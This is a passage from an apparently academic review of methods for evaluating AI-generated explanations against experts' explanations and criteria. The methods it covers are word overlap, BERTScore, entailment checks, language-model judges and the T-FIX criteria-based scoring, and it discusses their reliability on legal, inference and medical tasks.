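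On average, the four models judged between 25% and 32% of their own explanations invalid, but removing these usually changed the similarity to the experts' explanations by less than 0.01. Either the models rejected many good explanations, or the similarity scores are poor at detecting bad ones. The experts' explanations weren't always reliable either, since the experts rejected 11% of their own when they reviewed them.

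### Embeddings and entailment

Embedding similarity gives credit for paraphrase, but two texts on the same subject can score highly even if they make opposite claims. It also has no obvious zero point, so a cosine similarity of 0.5 means little unless the evaluator knows what unrelated explanations from the same field would score.

BERTScore matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using vectors that depend on the surrounding words. In the PredEx comparison, it ranked the experts' favourite model last. In *Vichara*, it put GPT-4o mini and Mistral ahead of the other two models, as the advocates did, but all four scores were within 1.4 points of each other. In *NyayaRAG*, it ranged only from 0.51 to 0.53. So measuring meaning instead of wording didn't reliably bring the scores closer to the lawyers' ratings.

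An entailment check tests whether one text follows from another. If each explanation follows from the other, they make the same claim. If only the model's follows from the expert's, the model may have left something out. This check can catch a contradiction that word overlap would miss, but two equally good reasons for a label need not follow from each other. For example, one lawyer might cite a passage on how long a company keeps data, and another a passage on why the company keeps it. Both passages support the label "data retention", but an entailment check would find no match.

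The judgement itself can also be uncertain. The four experts in the data used by Zuo and colleagues gave an average of 1.76 different labels to each sentence pair, and 1.50 after they withdrew the explanations they no longer accepted. The pairs came from a collection used to study disagreement, so ordinary pairs may be easier. Still, when experts disagree about what follows from a sentence, an automatic check can't agree with all of them.

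### Language models as judges

An evaluator can give a language model written criteria and have it score each explanation. G-Eval works this way, and its ranking of systems in *NyayaRAG* is encouraging, although averaging over many explanations probably cancelled out some of its mistakes. A model that ranks systems well can still score individual explanations unreliably.

Namazov and colleagues asked three openly available models to assess the same selections as the second expert, then compared their individual verdicts. Llama-3.1-70B agreed best with the expert on whether a selection was sufficient, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. But with only 30 selections, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Adding examples of the expert's assessments to the instructions lowered Llama's kappa to 0.30 and raised Gemma 2's from −0.03 to 0.20.

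A judge's score for an explanation can also depend on which other explanations it is shown. Zuo and colleagues asked models to rate the validity of their own explanations from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings averaged 0.80 when it rated one explanation at a time but only 0.50 when it rated all its explanations for the same sentence pair together. Seeing the alternatives may have made the model rate more strictly. An evaluator using a fixed cut-off would accept far more explanations when they were rated one at a time.

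Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models score the transcripts using identical definitions, but the average rank correlation between pairs of models was only 0.52. It was no higher when both models reported high confidence. Newer models disagreed less, but still substantially. Averaging all seven models' scores gave reliable rankings for ten of the thirteen measures, but reliable score levels for only five. A panel of models is therefore better suited to comparing explanations than to deciding whether one meets a fixed standard.

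### Checking explanations against experts' criteria

Researchers can also ask experts what a good explanation should mention, instead of asking them to write one. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and one expert corrected it. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that the patient is over 65.

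GPT-4o then splits each explanation into separate claims and gives 0 to any that are irrelevant or unsupported by the input. It gives each remaining claim 1 point for fully matching a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. The final score is the average over all claims. This method depends much less on wording than a comparison with a reference text does.

Suppose an explanation gives four reasons for predicting sepsis: the patient is 37, has high glucose, has low blood pressure and looks distressed. Under the study's rules, the reason about age gets 0.5 because it addresses the right factor but has the wrong value. If low blood pressure gets 1 and the other two get 0, the explanation's average score is 0.38. An explanation that mentioned only low blood pressure would score 1. The method therefore measures how much of an explanation the experts' criteria support, but not whether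 the explanation is complete. It also gives no credit for a valid reason that the experts left out of their criteria.

Havaldar and colleagues checked the procedure on 35 explanations. Machine-learning students judged GPT-4o 94% accurate at splitting explanations, 87% at filtering claims and 92% at comparing them with the criteria. Agreement between the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for splitting but only about 0.40 for the other two steps. The domain experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims each and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though less so in medicine. Each task had only one expert, so the criteria may also reflect preferences that others in the field don't share.

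### When word overlap is still the better choice

Word overlap takes almost no computation, and anyone with the two texts and the counting rule gets the same number. A language model may not apply even a simple counting rule consistently. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked their seven models to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide the total by the number of words in the transcript. Agreement was lower than for any other measure, with an average rank correlation of 0.23. Some models gave word counts about a tenth of the true number, and another gave a count more than twice the true number. Using the true word count raised the correlation to 0.47.

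Overlap scores are easiest to defend when the model and the expert both copy from the same fixed text, as in the privacy-policy studies. Anyone who doubts a score can then compare the two passages. A developer can also recalculate the scores after every change to a system and ask a lawyer to read the excerpts whose scores fell.

An evaluator who wants to use overlap as a sign of quality can first test whether the two are related on the task. Lawyers who haven't seen the overlap scores could rate a sample of excerpts with high, middling and low overlap for correctness, completeness, clarity and usefulness. The correlation between overlap and each rating would show which of these qualities, if any, overlap predicts for that kind of text.
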